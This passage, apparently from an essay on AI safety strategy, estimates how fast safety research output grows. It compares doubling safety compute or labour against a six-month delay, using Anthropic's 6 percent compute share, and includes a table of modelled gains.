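Safety work can be defined as whatever Anthropic counted as such in July, when it used 6 percent of the company's research computing power. If that share stays constant and research computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the computing power of the largest data centre, then safety and capability inputs grow at the same rate and their ratio stays at about 1 to 16.

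Computing power isn't the only input, however. Suppose that Greenblatt's formula also holds for safety research and that the number of safety researchers grows by 25 percent a year, the rate assumed in the earlier illustration. Output then grows by a factor of

1.25^0.55 × 3.3^0.45 = 1.13 × 1.71, or about 1.9 a year.

Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up in capability research to AI. If AI also speeds up safety research by a further factor of 1.7 each year, growth in safety effort rises to 3.3-fold, which equals the growth of computing power only by coincidence. If only people can do the research that matters, as a pessimist might think, growth would stay at 25 percent.

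Suppose output has always grown at a continuous rate g and continues to do so for the T years left. A six-month delay multiplies the final stock of research by e^(g/2). Doubling output from today onward increases the final stock by a fraction 1 − e^(−gT). If the laboratory doubles only the computing power, raising safety's share from 6 to 12 percent, output rises by 37 percent (2^0.45 = 1.37), and the stock gains 37 percent as much as it would if output doubled. The table gives the increase in the final stock.

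| Yearly growth in safety output | Time left | Double computing power only | Double computing power and labour | Delay by six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1 year | +7% | +20% | +12% |
| 1.9-fold | 1 year | +18% | +48% | +39% |
| 3.3-fold | 1 year | +25% | +70% | +81% |
| 1.25-fold | 3 years | +18% | +49% | +12% |
| 1.9-fold | 3 years | +32% | +86% | +39% |
| 3.3-fold | 3 years | +36% | +97% | +81% |

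Raising the computing share alone beats the delay only with three years left and slow research growth. Doubling both labour and computing power beats the delay in every row except the third. With one year left, this doubling and the delay are equally effective when output grows 2.6-fold a year. The arrival date, the growth rate and whether labour can double along with computing power can therefore each change which option is better.

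Taking the extra computing power from capability research would slow that research by about 3 percent and so delay an arrival one year away by about 11 days. This adds at most 4 percent to the stock and does not reverse any of the results.

Some uncertainties change the size of the benefit but not the ranking. If none of today's knowledge carries over but all later research does, doubling both inputs in the second row adds 100 percent instead of 48, and the delay adds 81 percent instead of 39, because the same additions go to a smaller stock. The difficulty of the problem also affects both options alike. If the required research could lie anywhere within four orders of magnitude, the original gains of 48 and 39 percent raise the chance of success by 4.3 and 3.6 percentage points.

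The ratio of safety to capability research has no effect on this comparison, but it can decide whether a dual-use project is worthwhile. A project that produces 1 unit of safety research for every 20 of capability research fails the test if the world's ratio is 1 to 16 and passes if it is 1 to 32. The first ratio is Anthropic's figure, and the second is the same figure with half of the safety work reclassified. Someone judging such a project should therefore settle the definition of safety research first. Someone choosing between more effort and more time would learn more from a second snapshot of the safety share and a count of the researchers who do the work, which together would start to show how fast safety research is growing.
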